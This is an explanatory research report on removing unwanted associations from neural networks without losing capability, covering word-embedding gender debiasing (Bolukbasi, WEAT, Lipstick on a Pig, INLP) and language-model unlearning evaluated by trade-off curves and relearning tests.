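# Can unwanted associations be removed from a neural network without losing capability?

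## What it means for an ability and an unwanted association to be separable

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. A training procedure adjusts the weights using examples. For a language model, the examples are mostly text written by people, which contains grammar and geography alongside stereotypes, abuse and advice on doing harm. The network learns all of it by the same process. Many researchers have tried to remove the unwanted parts, but this sometimes removes useful abilities too. In this report, the target is the association, attribute, knowledge or behaviour that someone wants to remove, and the capability loss is the resulting drop in performance on useful tasks.

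Word embeddings give the simplest example. A word embedding assigns every word a fixed list of numbers, a vector, and words that occur in similar contexts get similar vectors. One can add and subtract vectors number by number. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013) reported that "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives a vector whose nearest word is "queen". Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, then found both of these relations in an embedding trained on Google News:

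man − woman ≈ king − queen

man − woman ≈ computer programmer − homemaker

Both lines have the same left-hand side, so removing the difference between "man" and "woman" to eliminate the second relation would also eliminate the first.

The famous programmer analogy is slightly weaker evidence than it looks. The usual analogy code never returns a word that was already in the question. When Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019) removed that restriction in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, the programmer question returned "computer programmer". But the change also produced answers like "man is to king as woman is to king", and accuracy on a standard analogy test fell from 0.74 to 0.21. *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings* (2020) adds that "man is to apple as woman is to" yields "apples", which has nothing to do with gender. Still, Nissim and colleagues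 do not doubt that embeddings contain human biases, and there is better evidence than analogies. Bolukbasi and colleagues measured where occupation words fall between "she" and "he", and found that the positions correlated at 0.51 with crowd workers' ratings of how stereotyped each occupation is.

The same association can be knowledge in one use and prejudice in another, and nothing in the vectors marks which it is. A labour statistician needs the fact that most nurses are women, but that association is a prejudice in a program that ranks applicants for a nursing job. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore ask which words should be neutral "for the application in question". They also point out that forcing "grandfather" and "grandmother" to behave alike would lose the legal sense of "to grandfather a regulation". Language models raise the same problem. *Fairness through Difference Awareness*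 (2025) found that debiasing can make a model reverse correct answers about legitimate differences between groups, and *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) tests prompts that have the model classify group membership as relevant or irrelevant before it answers. A target for removal therefore needs a stated use, because otherwise we can't tell whether a change in the model's answers is a success or a loss of capability.

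### Directions, cosines and probes

Each Google News vector has 300 numbers, so each word corresponds to an arrow in a space of 300 dimensions. The geometry is the same as for arrows on paper, but with more coordinates. Larger networks produce such vectors at every stage of their computation, for words, images or whole passages. These vectors are called representations, and a representation that people store and reuse is called an embedding.

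The cosine of the angle between two vectors u and v measures how closely their directions match. It equals their dot product, u · v, divided by the product of their lengths. The dot product is the sum of the products of their corresponding entries. The cosine is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

A feature is a property of the input that the network encodes, often as a direction in the representation space. For example, averaging the differences between the word vectors in pairs such as she–he and woman–man gives a rough gender direction, and the further a word's vector extends along it, the more gendered the word is. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) collects many features that are encoded as directions, including sentiment, and some that are not. For instance, several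 language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which no single direction can capture.

Researchers usually look for features with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on labelled representations to predict a property from a weighted sum of the numbers in a vector. The probe's accuracy depends heavily on how they define the property. In a network trained on the board game Othello, probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece reached only 62–75% accuracy, as Lee and colleagues recount, while probes for "my piece" versus "your piece" reached 99%.

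A successful probe shows that a property can be read from a network, not that the network uses it. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), probes could read a property well above chance even though it had been random noise for the task the network was learning. If someone deletes a property and performance stays the same, the network may still have relied on it, because a redundant copy or another route through the network can preserve the behaviour, as Barez, Wu and colleagues note in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026).

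### What it costs to delete a direction

The basic tool of removal is projection, which deletes the part of a vector that lies along a chosen direction. If g is a direction of length 1, the vector w becomes

w′ = w − (w · g) g

If w = (0.6, 0.8) and g is the horizontal axis, (1, 0), the cosine between them is 0.6. Deleting the horizontal part of w leaves (0, 0.8), which has 80% of the original length. In general, if w has cosine r with g, deletion leaves a fraction √(1 − r²) of its length, by Pythagoras's theorem.

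Suppose a useful feature lies along a unit vector u, and later layers detect it by taking the dot product with u. Deleting the unwanted unit direction g turns u into u − r g, where r is the dot product of u and g. The new vector has length √(1 − r²), but its dot product with u is only 1 − r², so layers that do not adapt receive a weaker signal than the remaining length suggests. Retraining those layers can scale the signal back up, provided that it is still distinguishable from noise.

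| Cosine r with the deleted direction | Length left, √(1 − r²) | Signal at an unadapted reader, 1 − r² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 99.95% | 99.9% |
| 0.08 | 99.7% | 99.4% |
| 0.6 | 80% | 64% |
| 0.9 | 44% | 19% |

A word's vector loses little when the removed direction overlaps with it only slightly, because the loss grows with the square of r. The 0.08 row uses the average absolute cosine between 327 occupation words and the gender direction in the embedding that Bolukbasi and colleagues studied. Small losses do add up, though. Removing a hundred mutually perpendicular directions, each at cosine 0.08 with the same word, would leave that word's vector at 60% of its original length.

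### Separable in the data, the geometry or the behaviour

"Separable" has at least three meanings. In the data, it means the information to be removed and the useful information do not predict each other. For example, knowing that a noun is plural barely helps predict whether it refers to a woman, whereas "nurse" and "she" often appear together. In the geometry, it means the directions representing them in the network are nearly at right angles. In behaviour, it means removing one leaves the other working. These three properties do not necessarily occur together.

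An ability and an unwanted association are often separable. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) studied networks trained on photographs of birds in which the type of bird and the background tended to match. These networks relied on the background and failed on birds shown against a mismatched one. Yet they had learned the features of the birds almost as well as networks trained without the correlation, and retraining only the last layer greatly improved their performance on the mismatched photographs. The ability to recognize birds was therefore largely separable from the reliance on backgrounds, even though bird type and background were correlated in the training data.

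Removing one capability can affect another even when the two are stored in different weights. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) identified the weights that matter most for each of several capabilities and found almost no overlap between the sets (below 0.033 on a scale where 1 means identical sets). Deleting the weights for one capability could still affect another, presumably because one computation feeds into the other.

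Near-right angles are also weak evidence that a network treats two features independently. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes features as disentangled when their directions are at right angles, so that changing one leaves the others untouched, and adds that this is rarely perfect. But Lee and colleagues point out that in a space with many dimensions, almost all directions are nearly at right angles to each other, including random ones. In 300 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is about 0.05 in size on average. A small cosine shows only that deleting one direction will remove little of the other.

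Behaviour can also stay the same even when removal weakens the useful signal. At r = 0.6, an unadapted reader gets 64% of that signal, but if the task depends only on the signal's sign, every answer may stay the same.

Correlation in the data also varies in degree. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) gradually increased the dependence of one of three useful quantities on the concept to be erased. That quantity became harder to recover as the dependence grew, while the other two remained almost perfectly recoverable.

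### Reading a trade-off curve

Most removal methods have a strength setting. A trade-off curve plots how much of the unwanted association is removed against how much capability is lost as the setting rises. If the association disappears almost entirely before capability starts to fall, the curve bends sharply, and the two are separable by that method. If capability falls roughly in proportion to the amount removed, they are entangled, meaning they share structure so that changing one changes the other.

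One simple case has an exact curve. Allouah, Guerraoui and Koyejo (2025), in *Distributional Unlearning*, consider unwanted and wanted data that follow bell curves of the same shape with different centres. They measure distance by Kullback–Leibler divergence, roughly how badly one distribution predicts data from another. Let D be the divergence between the unwanted and the wanted data. Moving the edited data a distance α away from the unwanted data costs nothing up to α = D, and beyond that point the smallest possible damage to the wanted data is

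ε = (√α − √D)²

For α = 9, the damage is 1 if D = 4 and 4 if D = 1. If D = 0, the two kinds of data are identical and the damage is 9, one unit lost for every unit removed. The sharp bend and the proportional decline are therefore two extremes of the same formula, and the distance between the two kinds of data determines where a case falls between them.

Real networks show the same tendency, but less clearly. In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained six small language models on the same Wikipedia text, varying how much of the training kept biology apart from other subjects. They then applied unlearning, which changes a trained model's weights to remove some knowledge (the forget set, here biology) while keeping the rest (the retain set). With two unlearning methods, at equal forgetting, the least entangled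 models lost about a quarter as much performance on the retain set as the most entangled one. With a third method, the advantage was only 1.3-fold, with overlapping error ranges. The researchers acknowledge that keeping biology apart during training may have changed more than entanglement, but the data and unlearning methods were the same for all six models.

*You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026) measured how well erasing one concept from an image generator preserves neighbouring concepts. One erasure method scored 32 when the target was "castle", which had little measured entanglement, but only 1.8 when it was "dog", which had a lot.

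The trade-off curve depends on the removal method as much as on the model. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026), erasing information about race from text representations caused minimal loss when the method had labels for the useful task, and the trade-off was more noticeable without them. A gradual decline may therefore mean only that a better method is missing. In the experiment by Wybitul and colleagues, a method called RMU did about a hundred times less damage than one that pushes the weights far from their starting values. RMU scrambles the network's internal activity on forget-set text and leaves it alone elsewhere, but the knowledge appears to remain when tested.

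### Why a relearning test is also necessary

A trade-off curve measures how a model responds to questions, but a model can fail to produce knowledge that its weights still contain. A relearning test checks for this by briefly training the model on the target knowledge again. If the model regains the knowledge much faster than a model that never had it could learn it, the removal method had only suppressed it.

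Retraining may teach the model the answers afresh instead of recovering what unlearning left behind. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, avoided this problem by using facts that do not help one guess another, such as the years of unrelated events. They unlearned all the facts, retrained the model on four fifths of them and tested it on the remaining fifth. Any accuracy above chance therefore had to come from information still in the weights after unlearning. For every method tested, including RMU, retraining restored at least 88% of the original accuracy on facts from the model's original training.

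A model can still hold knowledge in its weights even when its outputs match those of a model that never had it. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a model that knew Korean until its outputs matched those of a model that had only ever seen English. When retrained on Korean, it relearned the language far faster than the English-only model learned it. A fresh network trained to copy the same outputs learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model, which indicates that the leftover knowledge was in the original model's weights.

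Newer unlearning methods vary a good deal in how well they withstand retraining. In *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025), retraining raised one unlearned model's measured knowledge from 15% to 58%. After 1,000 steps of retraining on two of five unlearned topics, another model answered only 9 of 60 questions on the other three.

Resistance to relearning can be misleading evidence of removal, because a badly damaged network is slow to learn anything. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) therefore measured changes on both general material and the target, and found that some of the models that seemed to resist relearning had collapsed. Where the changes were large but confined to the target, as with RMU, modest retraining restored about 27 percentage points of the forgotten accuracy.

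## Why the same word statistics produce useful knowledge and stereotypes

The difference between the vectors for "man" and "woman" leads from "king" to "queen" and also from "computer programmer" to "homemaker". Both results come from what the training procedure computes, which researchers have worked out in some detail for word2vec, the program that produced the Google News vectors.

### How word2vec turns counts into vectors

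The program goes through a text and pairs each word with its neighbours, for instance the five words on either side. "The nurse said she was tired" gives the pair (nurse, she), among others. Every word has a word vector w, used when it is at the centre, and a context vector c, used when it is a neighbour. For each real pair, the program also makes k fake ones by keeping the central word and drawing a neighbour at random from the whole text. It then adjusts the vectors so that the dot product w · c is high for real pairs and low for fake ones. More exactly, it treats 1/(1 + e^(−w·c)) as the probability that a pair is real, and adjusts the vectors to make these probabilities as accurate as possible.

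Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, derived the best value for each dot product. Suppose the text yields N real pairs in all, and write #(w,c) for the number that join w with c. The random draws produce the same pair about k · #(w) · #(c) / N times, where #(w) and #(c) count all the pairs containing each word. The best estimate of the odds that such a pair is real is the first count divided by the second. Since w · c is the logarithm of those odds,

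w · c = log [ #(w,c) · N / (#(w) · #(c)) ] − log k

The first term is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of the two words. It measures how much more often they occur together than they would by chance. It also equals log [p(c|w) / p(c)], where p(c|w) is the share of w's neighbours that are c. If we subtract the equation for one word from the equation for another, k and p(c) cancel:

(w₁ − w₂) · c = log [ p(c|w₁) / p(c|w₂) ]

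Now take some invented numbers. Let "she" have probability 0.04 near "nurse" and 0.01 near "doctor", and 0.08 near "queen" and 0.02 near "king". Then

(nurse − doctor) · she = log (0.04 / 0.01) = log 4 ≈ 1.39

(queen − king) · she = log (0.08 / 0.02) = log 4 ≈ 1.39

A queen is female by definition and a nurse is not, but training associates both words with women in the same way. The training objective uses only counts of neighbouring words, which are not labelled as reflecting definitions or stereotypes.

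"Nurse" minus "doctor" does not match "queen" minus "king" in every context. If "surgery" has probability 0.01 near "nurse" and 0.03 near "doctor", its log ratio is −1.10, while its log ratio for "queen" and "king" is probably close to 0. The two differences are therefore similar only in the part related to gender.

These equations are exact only if the vectors have enough dimensions to give every pair of words its own dot product. Three hundred dimensions are far too few for a large vocabulary, and Levy and Goldberg show that training then fits frequent pairs more accurately than rare ones. GloVe, another popular embedding method, fits its dot products directly to the logarithms of the counts and gives the same log ratios, apart from a constant for each word.

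### Why many word pairs share one direction

"Queen" minus "king" equals "woman" minus "man" only if the log ratios agree for every context word, from "she" to "throne". *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation of why real text comes close to this. In its model, a word is a list of yes-or-no attributes, such as whether it is feminine or masculine, or royal or common. Each attribute multiplies the chance of meeting a given context word by its own factor, whatever the other attributes are. "Queen" and "king" then differ only by the gender factor, and so do "woman" and "man". Taking logarithms turns the product of factors into a sum, so each attribute adds its own vector to the word's vector and the analogy is exact.

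The model predicts that embeddings built from the logarithms should complete analogies better than embeddings built from the raw ratios, and Korchinski and colleagues found that they did on Wikipedia text. They acknowledge that ambiguous words such as "bank" do not fit the model. The model also treats attributes as all-or-nothing, whereas the neighbours of "nurse" are feminine only to a degree. It still shows why a stereotype ends up along the same direction as a definition. If "nurse" appears with the same context words as "queen" and "woman", its vector acquires some of the component shared by their vectors.

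The account extends beyond word2vec. An embedding with few dimensions retains the strongest patterns in the table of PMI values, and how often two months occur together depends mostly on the interval between them. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) used these facts in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* to derive that the vectors for the months should form a circle. They found the circle in embeddings trained on Wikipedia and inside large language models. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) likewise traces concepts in next-word prediction models to the main patterns in their training statistics.

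### Measuring the associations

Analogies are a popular way to show stereotypes in an embedding, but the answers depend heavily on the wording and settings chosen. On the Google News vectors, the usual method completes "man is to doctor as woman is to" with "gynecologist", and "he is to doctor as she is to" with "nurse". Nissim and colleagues tried the first analogy with Bolukbasi and colleagues' method, varying the vocabulary size and the permitted distance between "doctor" and the answer, and got "doctors", "nurse", "midwife", "gynecologist" and "woman". Even "gynecologist" is hard to interpret because it may reflect the sex of the patients, just as the same vectors complete "man is to doctor as dog is to" with "veterinarian".

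Selective reporting makes this worse. The first version of a paper by Manzini and colleagues reported "black is to criminal as caucasian is to police". They had accidentally reversed the query, so the embedding had paired "caucasian" with "criminal" and "black" with "police". They corrected this in later versions, but when Nissim and colleagues repeated the queries from the third version, one of the reported answers ranked about 7,000th on average.

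Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, avoided much of this freedom by taking their word lists from psychology. Most of the lists come from studies using the Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people pair concepts. For example, people group flowers with pleasant words and insects with unpleasant ones faster than the reverse. The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) replaces reaction times with cosines between word vectors. It compares two sets of target words, such as flowers and insects, with two sets of attribute words, such as pleasant and unpleasant.

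1. For each target word, take its average cosine with the first attribute set and subtract its average cosine with the second. If "rose" averages 0.30 with the pleasant words and 0.10 with the unpleasant ones, it scores 0.20.
2. Subtract the average score of the second target set from that of the first, and divide by the standard deviation of all the target words' scores. The result is the effect size, which cannot exceed 2.
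3. Split the target words at random into two equal groups, over and over, and count how often the difference is larger than the real one. This gives the p-value.

Caliskan and colleagues ran ten such tests on a GloVe embedding trained on 840 billion words and symbols of web text. All ten came out in the same direction as in people. These are some of them:

| Target sets | Attribute sets | Effect size |
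|---|---|---|
| Flowers, insects | Pleasant, unpleasant | 1.50 |
| European American names, African American names | Pleasant, unpleasant | 1.41 |
| Male names, female names | Career, family | 1.81 |
| Science, arts | Male terms, female terms | 1.24 |
| Mental disease, physical disease | Temporary, permanent | 1.38 |

They also tested the names from a field experiment on hiring, in which otherwise identical résumés drew 50% more interview offers under European American names. The European American names were again closer to the pleasant words.

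The effect size measures how cleanly the two target sets separate, not how strong the association is. Halving every word's score would leave it unchanged because of the division in step 2. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) cites a proof by Ethayarajh and colleagues that WEAT systematically overestimates bias. The effect sizes are also not comparable with those from tests on people, because the "subjects" here are words.

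Caliskan and colleagues then tested nearly the same score against facts. For 50 occupation words, they compared closeness to female rather than male terms with the percentage of women in each occupation in the United States in 2015, and found a correlation of 0.90. For first names that both sexes use, such as Kelly and Taylor, the correlation with 1990 census figures was 0.84. The same quantity therefore measures a stereotype and estimates a labour statistic fairly well. The correlation does not establish that the embedding has the proportions right, because it would still be 0.90 if the embedding exaggerated every occupation's gender leaning by the same factor.

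### Whether prejudice is part of meaning

Joanna Bryson, one of the paper's three authors, interprets these results using the idea that a word's meaning is the way people use it. In *FAQ for our semantics paper* (2017), Bryson gives the example that "I need to go home and feed my" can precede "cat" or "dog" but not "justice", and such shared contexts make "cat" and "dog" similar in meaning. People's use of words also conveys that flowers are pleasant and that nurses are usually women. If meaning is use, these associations are part of meaning too, and a system that learns the language will learn them. An early draft of the paper, Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, made the stronger claim that "bias is meaning" and concluded that eliminating bias eliminates information.

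The draft uses "prejudice" only for harmful biases and argues that no algorithm can identify them from the statistics alone. Whether an association is harmful depends on how it is used, as in the earlier example of nurses, and on the society, because views of what counts as prejudice differ between cultures and change over time.

For this reason Caliskan-Islam and colleagues were sceptical of removing bias from embeddings, and preferred to correct what a system does with them. Their main example was translation from Turkish, which uses one pronoun for "he" and "she". In 2016 Google Translate turned the Turkish for "he or she is a doctor" into "He is a doctor", and the same sentence about a nurse into "She is a nurse". Across 50 occupations, the gender association of the word vector predicted the chosen pronoun almost perfectly. A rule at the output could offer both pronouns without changing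 the vectors. Bryson (2017), in *We Didn't Prove Prejudice Is True (A Role for Consciousness)*, compares such a rule to predictive text on a phone, which learns from ordinary language but never completes certain offensive words. In the University of Bath's *Biased bots*, Narayanan likewise recommended that developers treat biases as part of the language and define explicitly what is acceptable.

Because software that people talk to can change how they talk, Bryson (2016) also asked, in *Should we let someone use AI to delete human bias?*, whether technology companies should choose the new norms. Someone must also choose an output rule, but others can see and dispute a rule more easily than an edit to millions of numbers.

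The argument convincingly explains where stereotypes in embeddings come from, but it is a weaker case against removing them. Schmidt, in *Language is biased*, objected that the draft infers meaning too readily from similarity between vectors. An embedding is only a compressed table of word counts, so finding a stereotype there cannot prove a theory of meaning. Usage also conveys falsehoods as well as facts. Bryson's example is the strong association of the right hand with good and the left with bad, which nobody now takes as evidence about hands. Deleting that association would remove information about how people talk, but no information about the body.

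Even if an association is part of a word's meaning, it does not follow that removing it will do damage. The draft claims that changing the representation will necessarily hurt accuracy, but it does not measure the loss, which could be tiny for most tasks. It even recommends training on text with as little prejudice as possible, which would change the representation too. The published article dropped "necessarily" from its title and is more cautious, recommending explicit standards of acceptable behaviour. Bryson later described it as much more accurate than the draft.

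### Removing an association from the text

One way to test the claim is to change the text and see what else is lost. Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*, looked for the documents that contribute most to a WEAT score. Retraining an embedding without each document in turn would take far too long, so they subtracted one document's counts from the table, estimated how the vectors of the WEAT words would shift, and recalculated the score. The estimates closely matched the results of removing sets of documents and retraining (r² of at least 0.985).

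The researchers mainly studied the association of science with male terms and the arts with female terms in twenty years of *New York Times* articles. They removed the 10,000 articles that contributed most to it, less than 1% of the collection. In a word2vec embedding trained on the remaining text, the effect size fell from 1.35 to 0.11, with no significant change in accuracy on analogies. Removing articles at random almost never made a significant difference.

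Most of the influential articles affected the association in ways that made sense. Obituaries of male scientists strengthened it, as did a list of new members of the Academy of Sciences, almost all of them men. An article on the obstacles facing women in astronomy weakened it. Some influential articles used only synonyms for the science and arts words on the test's lists, so a search for sentences linking "physics" with "he" would have missed them.

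Part of this apparent removal comes from a weakness in WEAT, as Brunet and colleagues point out. Many of the influential articles contained "astronomy" or "hers", the rarest words in WEAT's lists. Rare words have few neighbours, so a handful of articles can move their vectors a long way, and WEAT gives them the same weight as common words. This helps explain why deleting only 0.07% of the articles could reverse the sign of the effect in a GloVe embedding. Brunet and colleagues confirmed the change with a second measure, projection onto a gender direction, but used the same word lists. The test that found little loss of capability was also coarse, because a general analogy score would hardly change if the embedding lost, say, the knowledge that most astronomers were men.

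Other deletion experiments had the opposite result. Korchinski and colleagues took co-occurrence counts from Wikipedia and, for each family of analogies, blanked every entry in which the two words of a pair occur together. Accuracy barely fell, which they explain with a model in which eight binary attributes define each word. This gives 256 possible words and a table of 65,536 entries. Pairs that differ only in gender, such as king–queen, occupy just 256 entries, or 0.4%, and the gender factor is still present in the others. Similarly, Karkada and colleagues removed every sentence that mentions two months together, and the months still formed a circle in embeddings of moderate size, because many other words also vary with the time of year.

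These results are probably compatible, because the experiments changed different things. The gender direction depends on the neighbours of thousands of words, so deleting direct pairs hardly affects it. A single word's position along that direction depends mainly on its own neighbours, so a few well-chosen articles can shift "astronomy" towards the female end without changing the direction.

### What a shared origin implies for removal

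Stereotypes and definitions come from the same word statistics, so a person has to distinguish them, for instance by listing words that should be neutral.

Stereotypes can be removed without removing useful knowledge, even though both come from the same word statistics. "Nurse" and "queen" have separate vectors, so (nurse − doctor) · she can be reduced from 1.39 to 0 without changing (queen − king) · she. Hard debiasing, the method of Bolukbasi and colleagues, relies on this. But the 1.39 also carried information about how many nurses are women, so removing it will hurt performance on tasks that depend on that information. The stronger the correlation, the larger the unavoidable loss.

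"Nurse" differs from "doctor" in how often it appears near "she", and also near "her", "midwife" and women's first names. An edit that corrects the dot product for one of these context words can leave the dot products for the others almost unchanged.

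## Removing the gender direction from word embeddings

Hard debiasing, which Bolukbasi and colleagues published in 2016, edits the vectors of a trained word embedding without retraining it. It targets two kinds of bias. In direct bias, a gender-neutral word is closer to one word of a gendered pair than to the other, as when "nurse" is closer to "she" than to "he". Indirect bias is an association between two neutral words that comes from gender. In the Google News vectors, for instance, "receptionist" is much closer to "softball" than to "football", probably because "receptionist" and "softball" are both associated with women.

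### How hard debiasing works

The method has three steps.

1. Find the gender direction. A single pair of words is a poor guide, because "man" can also mean humanity or serve as an exclamation. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore used ten pairs, including she–he, woman–man and daughter–son. Subtracting a pair's average μ from both of its vectors leaves two arrows of equal length that point in opposite directions. The gender direction g is the unit vector that best fits all twenty arrows, meaning that it maximises the sum of [(w − μ) · g]². This one direction accounted for most of the variation among the ten differences.

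2. Neutralise the words that should have no gender. Each one loses its component along g, and the algorithm then stretches the rest back to length 1:

   w′ = (w − (w · g) g) / ‖w − (w · g) g‖

   The double bars stand for the length of a vector.

3. Equalise pairs such as grandmother–grandfather. Let μ be the average of the pair, and let ν be μ without its component along g. The two new vectors are

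   ν + √(1 − ‖ν‖²) g and ν − √(1 − ‖ν‖²) g

   The plus sign goes to whichever word lay further along g.

A neutralised word w is at right angles to the gender direction g, so its dot product with both members of an equalised pair is w · ν. "Babysit" used to be much closer to "grandmother" than to "grandfather", and is now equally close to both. Direct bias is therefore zero by construction for every neutralised word and equalised pair.

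Equalising can also remove meaning, because the two words then differ only along g. For example, it removes the legal sense of "grandfather" in "to grandfather a regulation".

Bolukbasi and colleagues offer soft debiasing for cases where such distinctions matter. It applies one linear transformation T to the whole embedding, choosing T to minimise

‖(TW)ᵀ(TW) − WᵀW‖² + λ ‖(TN)ᵀ(Tg)‖²

Here W holds all the word vectors as columns, and N holds the neutral ones. The first term penalises changes in the dot products between word vectors, and the second penalises any remaining overlap between neutral words and the gender direction. The parameter λ sets the weight of the second term. The paper used λ = 0.2, and at that value soft debiasing removed fewer stereotypes than hard debiasing.

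### Who decides which words are neutral

Step 2 skips words that are gendered by definition, such as "queen", because it would otherwise delete much of the difference between "queen" and "king". To list these words, Bolukbasi and colleagues searched the dictionary definitions of 26,377 common words for terms such as "female" and "brother", then picked 218 words by hand. They call the choice subjective. When in doubt, they treated a word as neutral, as they did with words for clothing. The exempt list still includes "beard", "ballerina" and "feminism".

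To cover the full vocabulary of 3 million words and phrases, they trained a linear classifier on this list and used it to expand the list to 6,449 entries. The classifier was about 95% accurate when gendered and neutral words were weighted equally. But gendered words are rare, so even a small error rate among neutral words can wrongly exempt many of them. The classifier's F-score, which combines the share of words it labeled gendered that were in fact gendered with the share of all gendered words it found, was only 0.63.

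### What it removed and what it cost

Bolukbasi and colleagues generated the 150 best she–he analogies before and after hard debiasing and had ten crowd workers rate each one. The share that most raters judged stereotyped fell from 19% to 6%, while the number of appropriate analogies stayed about the same. The completion of "he is to doctor as she is to" changed from "nurse" to "physician". Some of the stereotyped pairs that remained, such as hostess–bartender, ballerina–dancer and diva–superstar, contain words from the exempt list.

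Removing the gender direction caused almost no measured loss of capability. On two tests that compare the similarity of word vectors with human ratings, the scores went from 62.3 to 62.4 and from 54.5 to 54.1. Accuracy on a standard set of analogies stayed at 57.0. With the full vocabulary, no score changed by more than 0.4.

These small changes follow from the geometry. The cosine between two words is the sum of a gender part, (w · g)(v · g), and a part from all the other directions. If both words have a cosine of 0.08 with g, the average magnitude for occupations, the gender part is only 0.0064. Neutralising two such words would lower a similarity of 0.500 to 0.497, which would barely affect results on a benchmark that ranks pairs of words by similarity.

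Indirect bias was harder to assess. Bolukbasi and colleagues defined the gender share of a similarity, β, as the fraction of it that disappears when both word vectors lose their component along g and are rescaled to length 1. For "receptionist" and "softball", β was 67%. But once the words have no component along g, β is zero regardless of any other gender cues in their vectors, so it cannot be used to test whether the removal was complete. The researchers also listed the occupations closest to the "softball" end of the softball–football axis. After debiasing, "infielder" and "major leaguer" replaced "receptionist" and "waitress" in the top five, but "bookkeeper" was still fourth.

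### Gender information in the other directions

In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) labelled each supposedly neutral word as male or female by its position along he − she in the original embedding, then tested whether those labels could be recovered from the debiased vectors. They ran the same tests on GN-GloVe, an embedding trained to concentrate gender in one coordinate.

| Test | Hard debiasing, before → after | GN-GloVe, ordinary GloVe → GN-GloVe |
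|---|---|---|
| Sort the 1,000 most gendered words into two clusters without using the labels; agreement with the labels | 99.9% → 92.5% | 100% → 85.6% |
| Train a nonlinear classifier on 1,000 gendered words; accuracy on 4,000 others | 98.25% → 88.88% | 98.65% → 96.53% |
| For occupations, correlate the original bias with the number of male-labelled neighbours | 0.747 → 0.606 | 0.820 → 0.792 |

Guessing would score about 50% on the first two tests. The remaining information is visible in the third, where "nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he" but is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". Gonen and Goldberg conclude that the gender direction is a way to measure a word's gender association but "does not determine it". They add that a résumé-screening program could still learn to favour men from such cues, even if it never used an explicitly gendered word.

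The earlier two-dimensional example shows why. If "nurse" is at (0.6, 0.8) and the first axis is the gender direction, projection leaves (0, 0.8), which the algorithm then stretches to (0, 1). Whether gender information survives depends on where the male-associated words are. If "captain" is at (−0.6, 0.8), it also moves to (0, 1), and the two words become indistinguishable. If it is at (−0.6, −0.8), it moves to (0, −1), and the second axis still separates the two words. The stretching also increases any gender cue on that axis by a quarter, because 1/0.8 = 1.25.

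Real embeddings resemble the second case because a word that often appears near "she" also tends to appear near other words with female associations. The labels come from the he − she direction, but many other directions also predict them.

These tests probably overstate how much prejudice is left. The most strongly gendered words in the experiment included "bra" and "breastfeeding" on the female side and "rookie" and "training camp" on the male side. Words about sport and words about clothing would form separate clusters even if nobody associated either topic with a gender. A classifier that recovers the original gender labels may therefore be detecting topics, and topic information is part of what makes an embedding useful.

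That overlap between gender and topic is also a reason to expect complete removal to harm capability. To stop every classifier from recovering the labels, an edit would have to blur the difference between sport and clothing, at least wherever that difference predicts the labels. Bolukbasi and colleagues found that deleting one direction out of 300 from most of the words lowered benchmark scores little, but a classifier could still recover the labels 89% of the time afterward. Their scores therefore don't show how much capability full removal would sacrifice.

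### Attempts at fuller removal

Several later methods recognise that one direction defined by word pairs is not enough.

Wang, Lin and colleagues (*Double-Hard Debias*, 2020) suspected that word frequency distorts the gender direction. To test this, they sampled the sentences containing "boy" twice and retrained the embedding. The length of the boy − girl difference changed by 5.8%, compared with 1.8% for man − woman. Their method therefore deletes one of the embedding's main directions of variation, which often reflect frequency, before applying hard debiasing. They test each candidate direction and delete the one whose removal leaves gendered words least clustered.

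In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) learn the gender directions from labelled words. They train a linear classifier to predict the gender labels, delete the directions it uses, and repeat. After ten rounds, a new linear classifier predicted the labels correctly 54.4% of the time, compared with 80.7% after deleting ten directions that people had chosen, such as she − he and daughter − son. Gender cues are evidently spread over directions that people would not think to list.

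Two other methods target nonlinear cues. *Shielded Representations* (Iskander, Radinsky and Belinkov, 2023) trains a small neural network to predict the label, shifts each vector towards the boundary where the network assigns the labels equal probability, and repeats with a new network. *MDR Cluster-Debias* (Du and Joseph, 2020) first maps all the vectors into a new space to flatten curved structure, then deletes the main direction of variation among the words nearest to "he" and "she".

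The results below come from different versions of GloVe and different word samples, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Method | Gender information, before → after | Usefulness, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Double-hard debiasing (Wang and colleagues) | Clustering: 100% → 55.5% | Analogies: 70.8% → 70.4% |
| Repeated linear removal (Ravfogel and colleagues) | Linear classifier: 100% → 49.3%; small neural network afterwards: 85.0% | Correlation with human similarity ratings: 0.373 → 0.489 |
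| Repeated nonlinear removal (Iskander and colleagues) | Nonlinear classifier: 100% → 69.9% | Correlation with human similarity ratings: 0.400 → 0.387 |
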